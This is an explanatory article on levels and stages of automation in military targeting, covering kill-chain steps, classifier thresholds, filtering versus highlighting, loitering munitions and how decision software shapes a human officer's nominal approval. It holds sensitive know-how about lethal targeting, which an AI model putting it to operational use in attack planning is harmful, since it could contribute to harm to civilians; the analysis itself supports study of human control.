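# Levels and stages of automation in military sensing, assessment, decision and weapon release

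## What are the ten levels and the four stages of automation?

Automation means giving a machine work that a person does or could do. Engineers rarely hand over all of it. A "level of automation" is a rank on a scale that runs from work done entirely by a person to work done entirely by a computer. Between these extremes, a computer may only list the choices, pick one and wait for a person's approval, or pick one and act at once. A "stage of automation" is a part of the work that can be automated: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, or carrying out the decision. Both terms come from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

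Military systems use computers for sensing, assessment, decision and weapon release. An air defence crew may have software that finds aircraft, software that sorts friendly aircraft from hostile ones, software that proposes a target, and a launcher that needs only a signal to fire. Often a person has to approve each attack. The levels and stages help people ask precisely whether that person still determines what gets attacked after computers have found and sorted the aircraft.

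The ten levels come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which ranked ten ways of dividing one decision between a person and a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the ranking and added the four stages.

### A scale written for undersea robots

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote their 188-page report under a US Navy contract. It deals with underwater vehicles that an operator controls remotely, using cameras and mechanical arms. Such vehicles searched the seabed, recovered lost objects and did repairs. Human divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. No robot could do one-off jobs underwater by itself. Remote-controlled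 vehicles were clumsy because the water was murky, their arms were far less dexterous than a human hand, and signals arrived late and noisy.

The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer on the vehicle can work on its own for a short time under restricted conditions. A person plans the work, gives the orders and watches, then reprograms the computer or takes over the controls if something goes wrong.

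One example is a system that T. L. Brooks was building in the same laboratory. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm through the job once, pressing a button to record positions, and entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Once the pull met less force, the nut was free and the computer returned control to the operator.

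*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) interprets Sheridan and Verplank's levels as a proposal for getting some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Sheridan gives another motive in his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. People then tended to think a system was either automated or not, and the scale was a way to talk about everything in between. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in the same book that the 1978 report was never meant to give any.

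### The ten levels, in two wordings

Most texts quote a condensed form of the levels, usually the version Parasuraman and two co-authors printed in 2000. That version has an earlier source, since Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) takes nearly the same list from a 1992 book by Sheridan. The 1978 table was more detailed. Johnson and colleagues describe it as three pages long, with one column for what the human does, another for what the computer does, and arrows showing which step depends on which. Its short descriptions also differ from the familiar ones. Designing Buildings' *Automation*, an unsigned reference entry, is not a strong authority, but it stays close to the older descriptions and is useful for comparison.

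| Level | Condensed version (1992, 2000) | 1978 version, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person takes every decision and action | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore |
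| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The computer selects an action; the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person | The same |
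| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked | The same |
| 9 | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to | The same |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

Some of these differences matter. The 1978 scale measured who decides, and even at its lowest level a computer carries out the job. Brooks's nut program fits there because a person chose the action and a machine performed it. The later, condensed wording combines deciding with acting. Its level 1 has the person taking all the actions too, so a program like Brooks's has no obvious place on the list.

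The level at which the computer suggests a single option also changed, from level 3 in the 1978 report to level 4 in the later text. Many writers cite the 1978 report but quote the later text, which hides this change.

For weapons, the most important change was at level 6, where "in plenty of time to stop it" became "a restricted time to veto". The difference may matter little for a robot arm on the seabed, but it matters a great deal for a missile battery, since an operator with ample warning can check the computer's decision, while one with a few seconds can only choose whether to trust it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original table's list of functions includes requesting options, selecting, approving, starting and telling, but not stopping, although level 6 depends on it.

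### Suggestion, consent and veto

From here on, level numbers refer to the condensed version of the scale. The steps from level 4 to level 6 matter most for the control of force. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes them as three kinds of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate. With authority to recommend, the subordinate may propose a course of action, and the supervisor decides both what to do and who does it. With approval authority, the subordinate submits a plan and cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts it. With override authority, the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in.

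Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that calls out a manoeuvre, such as "climb", when it predicts a collision. The pilots then have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. Inagaki puts the system at level 4 because the pilots can disregard the call if they are certain it is wrong, and because the system cannot move the aircraft. If the system were connected to the autopilot, the aircraft would climb when a pilot pressed a button at level 5, and would climb unless a pilot pressed a button at level 6.

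At level 4 the operator flies the manoeuvre, while at level 5 the operator only consents to it with one press. Because level 5 requires consent, the action does not go ahead if the operator is distracted, overloaded or dead and fails to respond. At level 6 it does, because the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action.

A system can limit the user's time to respond and still require approval, rather than acting unless the user vetoes it. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software in which people and computer agents explore data together, describes an agent that proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The change happens only if the user clicks "accept".

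Miller also warns that a supervisor may be unable to override the system in time, and that the override may itself make the system unstable. This warning applies to any fast system.

### One decisive step

Sheridan and Verplank wrote the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", a phrase in the title of their 1978 table that later copies leave out. Johnson and colleagues think much of the trouble with the levels began when researchers applied them to whole systems and teams instead. Their example is the robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The cars were fully autonomous at finding their way over a set course, but not at getting to the shop and buying groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The nut program, for example, was fully autonomous at deciding, between one pull and the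 next, whether to go round again.

So a level applies to a machine performing a particular task. Calling a weapon system "level 5" conveys very little unless the writer names the step, which might be the launch, the choice of target or the whole defence of a ship. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it treats any increase in automation as a loss of human control. Shneiderman proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and wants designers to aim high on both. This is a fair objection to using the scale as a design goal, but the scale works better as a description of a single step, where the computer either waits for approval or does not. The 2025 survey of data-exploration software still sorted its systems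 by the ten levels. It found only five of the levels in use, the highest being software that acts by itself and then informs the user.

### The four stages

Another gap in the scale is that it mostly covers choosing and acting, although computers also watch and interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and air defence was among their opening examples. They started from a simplified account of how people handle information, in which a person senses something, perceives it and holds it in memory, makes a decision, and then responds. They acknowledged that these steps overlap in practice. They matched each step to a function that a computer can take over to any degree, from not at all to entirely.

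**Information acquisition** is sensing and registering data. At a low level, the computer moves the sensors, as when a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At a moderate level, it organizes the incoming data, for example by ranking aircraft by priority or highlighting one that may be in trouble. At a higher level, it filters the data.

Highlighting marks some of the data and leaves the rest visible, so an operator who doubts the computer can check what it passed over, whereas filtering hides the rest. Inagaki gives an example from aviation. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors may detect it at once, but the fire bell and main warning lights stay off until the aircraft reaches a certain height, say 400 feet, or until some time, say 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed at which the crew is committed to taking off. The designers had good reason to delay the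 alarm, since engineers concluded after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that suppressing some alarms is sometimes better than overwhelming operators with all of them. But how well a filter works depends on how well its designers foresaw the situation, and the crew cannot correct for information they don't have.

**Information analysis** is drawing inferences from the data. At a low level, the computer extends a trend, for example to predict where a neighbouring aircraft will be in a few minutes or how hot a reactor will get. At a higher level, it combines several measurements into one picture. On some airliners, it compares the aircraft's position, height and flight path with a worldwide terrain database and shows the ground ahead in red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft, so the pilot doesn't have to calculate it.

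**Decision selection** is choosing among possible actions, and the ten levels apply here directly.

**Action implementation** is carrying out the choice, where the machine replaces a person's hand or voice. The 2000 paper's example is a photocopier. Someone who needs copies of ten pages for five people can sort and staple them by hand, let the machine sort them, or let it sort and staple them. The decision is the same each time, but the amount of manual work differs.

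A system usually has different levels of automation at different stages. The collision-avoidance system does all the tracking and prediction, suggests one manoeuvre, and leaves the flying to the pilots. Calling it a level 4 system is correct but leaves out most of what it does. Its automation profile, which gives its level at each of the four stages, is far more informative.

The profile is only a rough description of a system. Parasuraman and colleagues described a continuum for acquisition and analysis, with examples but no numbered levels, so at least the first two numbers in any four-number profile are the writer's own. Miller finds even the four categories coarse and prefers to name the task. For instance, "acquisition automation is high" might mean that the computer decides where to point the sensors and reports its choice to the operator. Miller also points out that neither levels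 nor stages cover resources. An assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must ask above $100, even if both follow the same procedure. Likewise, software that may commit twenty missiles has more autonomy than software that may commit only one.

### Where analysis ends and decision begins

The border between the second stage, analysis, and the third, decision, is important because designers and lawyers tend to treat what comes before it as mere information. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish the two stages. Analysis infers what is the case, while a decision also involves explicit or implicit assumptions about the costs and values of the possible outcomes, which are uncertain.

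If a smoke detector displays "70 percent chance of fire", that counts as analysis. An alarm that sounds at 70 percent but not at 60 also contains a judgement, because somebody had to weigh missed fires against false alarms to set the threshold. A person who hears only the alarm gets the fact and the judgement together and cannot separate them.

Applied strictly, the test also catches functions that the four-stage model assigns to earlier stages. The silent fire bell is a filter, so it belongs to acquisition. Yet its designers judged that startling a crew at the wrong moment would be worse than telling it late, which is a judgement about costs. Values can therefore enter at the first stage, and the division into facts first and choices later does not quite hold under the model's own criterion. The criterion remains useful for asking whose view of the costs is built into any piece of software.

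Other writers define decisions more broadly. Inagaki, following research on how experienced people decide in the field, treats diagnosing a situation as one kind of decision and choosing what to do about it as another. An expert system that offers several diagnoses with a confidence rating for each is then at level 2 or 3, and one that shows only the most likely diagnosis is at level 4. Under the 2000 model, the same program would be doing analysis and would have no level. Software that labels an aircraft "hostile" has therefore made a decision in Inagaki's view, but under the 2000 model it may only have supplied information. Many official assurances about human control depend on which view one takes.

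### What automation does to its users, and the advice that follows

Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. They therefore wanted designers to judge any proposed level first by its effect on human performance, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes, and to repeat the evaluation if the results were poor. They looked at mental workload, the loss of skills that people no longer practise, and two other effects that recur throughout the literature on weapons.

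*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. It tends to suffer when a computer makes the decisions, because people are less likely to notice changes they did not make themselves and stop keeping track of evidence they no longer weigh. *Complacency* is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough. It is worst with equipment that is very reliable but not perfect. Users stay alert when an aid fails every tenth time, but not when it fails once in a thousand.

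*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for contrary evidence, is closely related to complacency. Unlike a complacent operator, who is not watching, a biased one may watch intently and still accept the computer's answer instead of doing their own search.

These effects are the basis for the advice on high-risk functions, where errors are likely enough and harmful enough to matter. Information automation may be high if it is reliable. Decision automation should go no higher than level 4, at which the computer suggests an option and a person decides whether to carry it out. The advice includes an exception for emergencies that leave a human no time to respond, such as those requiring the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor. This exception is awkward for air defence, where operators normally lack time to respond.

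If designers nonetheless automate a risky decision heavily, the 2000 paper recommends leaving part of the last stage to a person, an idea called last-stage error trapping. Someone who must perform a deliberate, physical act before anything irreversible happens has one more chance to notice that the computer has chosen wrongly. The paper acknowledges that this safeguard can fail, because people do many things so automatically that they regret them a moment later. An operator who has pressed the same key two hundred times that week may press it again without thinking.

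Leaving the last step to a human can also introduce errors. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity alarm sounded. The pilots began to climb at once, but they had earlier extended the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft in descent, and did not retract them. The aircraft hit the ground. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes at full thrust could have prevented the crash. Requiring a human to act at the last stage protects against a wrong decision by the computer but not against the human's own mistakes, so a designer has to know which is more likely.

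Researchers have since run experiments with aids that sometimes fail to test how well the preference for information automation holds up. This preference permits a system in which computers do nearly all of the watching and interpreting, and a person makes the choice.

### Nominal and effective authority

*Nominal authority* is the formal right to approve or refuse an action. *Effective authority* is the power to determine which outcomes occur, whoever formally approves them. On the ten-level scale the two seem to increase together, since a computer that only lists options ranks well below one that selects and acts. Johnson and colleagues doubted this ordering. They asked "Who holds the power in this relationship?" if whoever fetches the options can also filter them and the chooser has no other way to learn what the options are.

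Suppose an executive asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Los Angeles. The assistant offers three flights and leaves out a fourth that is cheaper and direct. The executive chooses freely among the three, with full formal authority, but pays more and has to change planes. This is level 3, in the half of the scale where the human has more control. A second assistant finds all four flights, recommends the direct one, lists the others below it and books when told to. Although this is level 5, the executive has more say over the outcome than in the first case.

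The executive in the first case regains power if there is an independent way to find out what other flights exist, such as checking the airline's website. Such a check remains possible when information is highlighted, but not when it is filtered out. It also takes time, so an executive with ten seconds before the next meeting will choose from the three flights on the desk even if the website is available.

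## How do the stages map onto sensing, assessment, decision and weapon release?

Writing an automation profile for a weapon system starts with a list of the tasks in an attack. Armed forces publish such lists in their doctrine, the official guidance on how they plan and fight. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on choosing and attacking targets, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes two kinds of targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets that staff know about early enough to schedule, such as a bridge, while dynamic targeting is for targets that appear after the plan is issued, such as a rocket launcher that has just driven out of a barn.

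Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Their nickname, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, is the "kill chain". Crews go through the same steps for planned targets, mostly to confirm earlier decisions. A single step often contains several of the four stages of automation, because the steps organize people and equipment while the stages are kinds of work.

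### From finding to firing

An attack starts when staff draw up a plan that names areas to watch. A drone camera, a radar warning receiver or a special forces team then reports an object. Cueing the sensors and detecting the object both belong to the information acquisition stage. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders not to task sensors without an idea of what they may collect, so even at this stage the data depend on what people expect, and sensors detect nothing on a road that nobody thought worth watching.

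The find step also includes some analysis. Staff classify each new object as needing attention now, able to wait for the next plan, not a target, or undetermined. In the fix step, they focus more sensors on the object. By the end, they should have a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. All three are inferences, so they belong to information analysis.

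Tracking is harder to assign to a stage. Recording a truck's successive positions is acquisition, but concluding that the truck leaving a tunnel is the one that entered it is an inference. Tracking seems best placed under analysis, because its typical error is mistaking one vehicle for another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a crew that loses the track to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step.

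Classifying and identifying an object are also part of analysis. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of combat identification. Crews establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of aircraft or vehicle it is, and then, when possible, its intent, which they may infer from its path relative to friendly forces. Judging intent depends most on the assumptions of whoever wrote the software, because a camera can record a vehicle's shape but not what its crew intends.

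Most of the decision selection happens in the target step. Staff check that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also do "weaponeering", calculating how much of a given weapon would produce the desired effect. The inputs include the target's size, shape and hardness, the height and angle of the attack, and how much damage the commander wants. Predicting the damage is analysis, and choosing a weapon is a decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally want several solutions for each target, in order of effectiveness. A program that produced such a list would be at level 2 or 3 of the ten-level scale, and one that offered only the top solution would be at level 4.

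Staff also estimate civilian harm at this point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a numerical process alone to decide a strike that may kill civilians. The estimate therefore only informs the commander, who must judge whether the expected harm is acceptable. The target step ends with approval.

Launching and guiding the weapon belong to the action implementation stage. Aborting an attack is a new decision that requires its own sensing and analysis. For example, somebody has to see that a bus has turned into the street, realize what it means and choose to divert the missile. This is why the Joint Chiefs of Staff want crews to keep checking identity throughout the engagement. After impact, the assess step starts with information acquisition again, as sensors examine the damage, and may end with a recommendation to attack again.

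### Where a ranked target list belongs

Ranking affects which targets are likely to be attacked, although it looks like analysis because nothing leaves the list and nobody has yet chosen a target. In planned operations, the approved list of targets is usually longer than the available aircraft and munitions can handle, so staff draw a "cut line" across the draft list to show which targets the force will probably attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the line is only an estimate. Urgent new targets may displace old ones, and the force may still attack something below the line. Even so, a target ranked 12th when there are weapons for 15 is much more likely to be attacked than one ranked 60th.

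Parasuraman and colleagues treated ranking aircraft by priority as a moderate level of acquisition, which fits a controller who uses the ranking to decide where to look first. Ranking incoming missiles by time to impact is analysis, because it orders them by a predicted fact. If the ranking also weighs how much each target matters, it includes a value judgement and begins to select the action. All three rankings might use the same mathematics, so the stage depends on what goes into the ranking and what people do with it.

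Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system, predicts where an incoming missile will land and may suggest letting it fall, to save munitions, if it threatens nothing important (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). The prediction belongs to the analysis stage, while the suggestion is a level 4 decision that depends on somebody's list of what is worth defending. An operator whose screen shows only missiles "to intercept" receives the prediction and the suggestion combined.

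The safest approach for a profile is to split a ranking into two tasks, predicting the facts and applying the weights, and to record who chose the weights.

### The value judgement in a classifier's threshold

A classifier is software that sorts objects into categories. It usually gives each object a score, such as a 63 percent probability that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and labels the object if the score passes a threshold. As with the smoke alarm, the label already reflects a judgment about how serious different mistakes would be.

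The cost implied by a threshold is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, $F$ the harm of wrongly flagging a civilian vehicle, and $M$ the harm of missing a launcher. Flagging the vehicle carries an expected harm of $(1-p)F$, and leaving it alone carries an expected harm of $pM$. Flagging is the less harmful choice when $(1-p)F < pM$, which rearranges to

$p > F/(F+M)$.

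A threshold of 0.9 is therefore right only if wrongly flagging a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a launcher. Imagine a district with 50 launchers and 950 civilian trucks, and a classifier whose probabilities are accurate. It might perform like this:

| Threshold | Launchers flagged (of 50) | Civilian trucks flagged (of 950) | Implied judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 2 | A wrong flag is nine times as bad as a miss |
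| 0.5 | 42 | 10 | The two are equally bad |
| 0.2 | 48 | 24 | A miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 finds 18 more launchers and puts 22 more civilian trucks on the list, with the same sensors and classifier. An engineer can't determine which row is correct through technical skill alone. A programmer who leaves the threshold at the software's default of 0.5 treats a missed launcher and a wrongly flagged truck as equally bad, even without intending to make that judgement.

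The harm of a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. A threshold of 0.2 may be sensible if an analyst carefully checks every flagged vehicle, because a mistake then wastes only a few minutes of work. But if the officer who approves attacks accepts nearly every flag, the same mistake may kill the driver. A threshold that was reasonable when a team had an hour for each vehicle can become dangerous when one person has a minute. Engineers therefore need to know how people behave at the later stages to set the threshold properly.

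The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are right. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that it is hard to predict how a trained classifier will react to data very different from its training examples. For example, if it scores snow-covered tractors at 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 would not protect their drivers.

Showing people the probabilities instead of the labels lets them make the judgement themselves, but only if they have time. Nobody can weigh a thousand probabilities in an afternoon, so a busy headquarters will need a threshold. The commander could at least choose that threshold knowingly, and a profile could record the choice as a human act. The U.S. Air Force already calls positive identification a "decision", which describes it better than "information" when a label can put a vehicle on a target list.

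### Weapons that go through the stages again

Unlike an unguided artillery shell, a homing weapon senses its surroundings, interprets what it detects, selects an object and steers towards it. The weapon therefore repeats all four stages itself after a person has approved the launch.

In the NATO collection *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, the Dutch marine and legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that the central human decision comes at the last moment when people can still influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it is the last moment when reprogramming is feasible, which may be long after launch. For a platform sent to find and attack enemy tanks in an area, it is the launch of the platform, even though the platform fires its own munition later.

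Roorda concludes that a weapon doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a bus in every setting, as long as a person who knows how it works sends it only where its effects will be lawful. That person must consider the situation, the weapon's likely behaviour, the quality of the intelligence, the legal and military requirements, and how things might change before the weapon strikes.

This is a strong argument about where responsibility lies, and it fits ordinary practice, since nobody expects a shell to identify what it is about to hit. But predicting how the situation might change gets harder the longer the weapon searches. An officer can predict fairly confidently what will be on a stretch of road in the next ten seconds, but not in the next six hours.

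When an officer approves a missile strike on a vehicle they have seen, the approval covers that particular vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target, and some of these attack without further approval. People decide beforehand where and for how long such a weapon may circle and what category of target it may attack, but the weapon selects the individual object.

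A profile should therefore list the launch and the weapon's own search in separate rows. The launch is at level 5 if a computer proposes it and a person approves it. The choice of a particular tank is at level 10 if the weapon neither reports its choice nor waits for a response, and at level 6 if an operator on a video link has a few seconds to veto it. "A human approves every launch" is true in both cases, so it doesn't show the level at which the target is chosen.

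The same nesting occurs above the weapon. In the NATO process that Roorda's chapter describes, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as electric power or military supply. The commander's staff pick targets within those sets, and the unit assigned the mission repeats much of the planning in finer detail. Each group chooses from what the group above has allowed, and a pilot at the end of the process may have very little left to choose.

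The stages can also merge, or later ones can feed information to earlier ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out all six steps alone, with a much shorter approval process. Munitions can send back data that help find the next target. The U.S. Air Force describes crews establishing that a target is valid, then searching recorded data to trace it back to its base, so the end of one attack becomes the sensing stage of another.

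### A scored example

Suppose an army uses drones and software to find rocket launchers in a district where 240 vehicles are moving. The software flags 18 of them and proposes attacks one at a time. In this hypothetical profile, only the decisions have numbered levels of automation.

| Task | Stage | Level | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point the drones' cameras | Acquisition | High | Staff mark the search areas each morning |
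| Detect vehicles | Acquisition | High | Nothing |
| Track each vehicle | Analysis | High | An analyst reconnects broken tracks |
| Flag likely launchers | Analysis | Moderate: highlights 18 of 240 | The approving officer can inspect all 240 |
| Rank them by threat | Analysis, with some decision selection | High | The commander set the weights last month |
| Select a target and munition, then release the weapon | Decision selection and action implementation | 5 | The officer approves or refuses each attack |
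| Guide the munition | Action implementation | High | Nothing |
| Abort | Decision selection | 1 | The officer watches the video and can divert the munition until ten seconds before impact |

Then a software update changes the fourth row. The classifier still flags the same 18 vehicles at the same threshold, but the map and its images now show only those vehicles. The change from highlighting to filtering raises the automation of that task from moderate to high. Parasuraman and colleagues put filters under acquisition, but this filter acts on the classifier's labels, so it belongs under assessment.

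No other row changes. The officer still receives one proposal at a time and can still refuse it or abort. Weapon release stays at level 5 after the update.

The update nevertheless changes which of the classifier's errors the officer can catch. Suppose 15 of the 18 flagged vehicles are launchers, three are civilian lorries, and the classifier has missed five more launchers. Before the update, an officer who had heard that the enemy hides launchers under hay could look through the unflagged vehicles and perhaps find one of the five. After the update, the officer cannot do this because those five are not on the screen.

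A filter can also make false alarms harder to recognize while leaving them all visible, as happens with the three lorries after the update. Before it, the officer could see that one flagged lorry was parked outside a dairy among ten others just like it, and conclude that it probably carried milk. The filter removes the other ten because the classifier correctly did not flag them. The officer can still refuse the attack but has lost the best reason for refusing.

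An old experiment for the US Army shows how much this kind of additional knowledge can matter. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, had people without air defence experience identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. There were five clues to an aircraft's identity. The computer used four, and people had to work out the fifth for themselves. The experiment compared four arrangements:

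- People made every identification.
- The computer directed people to the aircraft whose clues conflicted most.
- The computer made the identifications, and people could reverse them.
- The computer made every identification alone.

These arrangements run from no automation to full automation within assessment alone, before anyone proposes an attack. Every arrangement that involved people did better than the computer alone when there were few aircraft, but with many aircraft, people kept their full advantage only if the computer directed them to the difficult cases. The study was small and its simulation simple, so the size of the effect probably would not carry over to a real air defence crew. The reason for the effect is still plausible, since people helped most where they knew something the computer did not.

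Directing people's attention helped in the experiment, but that result alone does not support filtering. The computer in the experiment sent people the cases where its own evidence was weakest, whereas the filter in the example shows the officer the vehicles with the highest scores and hides all the borderline ones below the threshold. A design closer to the experiment would have shown the officer the vehicles that scored just above and just below the threshold.

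### What a single number conceals

"Level 5" describes the example correctly both before and after the update, so anyone who knows only that number cannot tell that the officer no longer sees 222 vehicles. A critic could instead cite the munition's guidance, where people do nothing, and call the system fully automated, while the manufacturer could cite the abort, which a person decides without help, and call it level 1. An average would be meaningless because the levels are ranks, and the step from 4 to 5 is not the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

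Common labels have the same weakness. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found 154 systems with some automated targeting and classed 50 as "decision aids" because people kept the decision to engage. The software in such a system may detect, track, prioritize and even select the targets. The label therefore covers both a program that only marks objects on a video and one that leaves the operator only to press a button to engage.

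Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a team led from the US Army Research Laboratory, consider it too little human control when a person presses a button at a computer's prompt without understanding the situation. They also warn that AI in command systems may limit human oversight of decisions well before a weapon is involved. Level 5 includes both officers who understand the situation and officers who don't, since both approve the attack by pressing the same button.

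Even with a full profile, two careful people could score the same system differently if they divided the work more or less finely. Someone who merged the first five rows of the example into one task called "find launchers" would rate it "high" both before and after the update, so the ratings would not show the change from highlighting to filtering. A task should therefore be small enough that one person or one program clearly does it.

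They might also disagree about whether earlier decisions count as human control. The commander set the threat weights a month before the attack, and staff marked the search areas that morning. Counting these decisions is reasonable if the commander and staff knew what their settings would do and could change them when the situation changed. It is much less reasonable if the commander accepted default values during a briefing and has since left the country. Recording the date of each human act would help to distinguish these cases.

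Allies can place the same task in different phases. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintains that positive identification always belongs to the mission planning and execution phase only when the target is dynamic, which leaves room to identify a planned target earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put identification in the fix step of the execution phase and have crews use that phase's steps to confirm planned targets too. For a planned strike on a warehouse, one profile might therefore show a new identification on the day of the attack, while another might show only the identification analysts made when they put the warehouse on the target list.

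## How can automated sensing and assessment settle a decision that a human approves?

An officer at level 5 can refuse any attack that the software proposes, even when sensing and assessment are automated. But the officer's decision depends on which objects appear on the screen, which actions are offered, how dangerous each object seems and how much time there is to look, and software can affect all of these. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, a commentary from a Canadian policy institute, gives much the same list for strikes that a human formally authorizes.

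Correcting one of these influences may do nothing about another. For example, giving an officer an extra hour doesn't help if the officer cannot see the object at all.

### Removing options from view

Suppose sensors detect 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. The software flags 90 percent of the hostile objects and 5 percent of the other 900, and a reviewer sees only the 135 flagged objects. Although this is a decent classifier, 45 of those objects, or one in three, are false alarms, because harmless objects outnumber hostile ones nine to one.

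Assume that the reviewer approves all 90 correct flags. A reviewer who rejects 80 percent of the false flags wrongly approves 9 attacks, out of 99 approved in total. One who rejects only 20 percent wrongly approves 36, out of 126. The stricter reviewer prevents 27 more wrongful attacks, so the human check is clearly useful. But even a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 90 attacks and never learn about the ten hostile objects that the software missed.

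How much the ten missed objects matter depends on the mission. If an army is hunting for parked launchers, it fails to attack the ones it misses, which harms no civilian directly. If the objects are incoming aircraft, the ten may kill the people the reviewer is defending. A filter can also indirectly increase wrongful attacks by hiding context that helps reviewers spot false flags. The officer in the earlier example could no longer see the ordinary lorries parked beside the flagged one. Without that kind of context, a reviewer who would otherwise catch 80 percent of false flags could catch far fewer.

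The share of approved attacks that are wrong also depends on how many of the objects are hostile. If the same software and the more careful reviewer work in a quieter district, where only 20 of 1,000 objects are hostile, the software flags 18 hostile objects and 49 harmless ones. The reviewer still rejects 80 percent of the false flags, but about 10 of the 28 approved attacks are wrong. That is more than a third, compared with one in eleven before, even though the software and the reviewer are as accurate as they were.

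Filtering settles the decision only when the reviewer has no other way to find the hidden objects. A second sensor, a report from nearby troops or access to the unflagged files can reveal them, though access alone is less effective than it sounds. A reviewer who opened 50 of the 865 hidden files at random would have only about a 45 percent chance of finding any of the ten.

A ranking can act as a filter even if it hides nothing. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that software that prioritizes targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. If the reviewer works down the list and gets through 60 of the 135 flags before the shift ends, the 75 ranked lowest go unreviewed, just as if the software had removed them.

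### Setting the list of choices

Software can also limit which actions an officer considers against an object in plain view. Blanchard and Bruun divide decision-support software into programs that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. One of their examples of the last kind is a chatbot that an American startup advertised for choosing munitions. If an officer asks such a program which bomb to use, the list it returns will leave out actions other than bombing.

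Language models can produce much broader lists. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, distinguishes systems that gather and display battlefield data from systems that propose and refine courses of action, such as Thunderforge, a US Defense Department project to bring AI agents into military planning.

An officer who has to stop a convoy might receive three proposals from planning software. The first destroys a bridge that a town needs, the second hits the convoy in a village, and the third hits it on an open road but uses the last heavy munitions. The officer picks the third, which looks sensible beside the other two. The software does not propose waiting two hours until the convoy reaches a checkpoint where ground troops could stop it, because it has no data on those troops. Like the executive who saw only three of the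 four flights, the officer chooses freely, but the outcome depends a good deal on which options are listed.

A list of proposals can settle the decision when the officer can only choose from it and refusing every proposal would have serious consequences. At level 5, the officer may always refuse them all. But if there are three proposals for stopping a convoy that will fire its missiles tonight, refusing all three means letting it fire. The list no longer settles the decision if someone else can write a fourth proposal in time.

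Asking the same program again may not produce a different recommendation. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested whether language models would change their recommendations when the circumstances gave them good reason to. The test used 20 business scenarios with two options each. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one before and one after alignment, the training by which a vendor gives a model its values. Alignment made Llama much less able to switch, and the commercial models were at least about as rigid as the aligned Llama. Park also calculated that reversing a recommendation a model gives 99 percent of the time takes roughly three times as large a shift in its behaviour as reversing one it gives 90 percent of the time.

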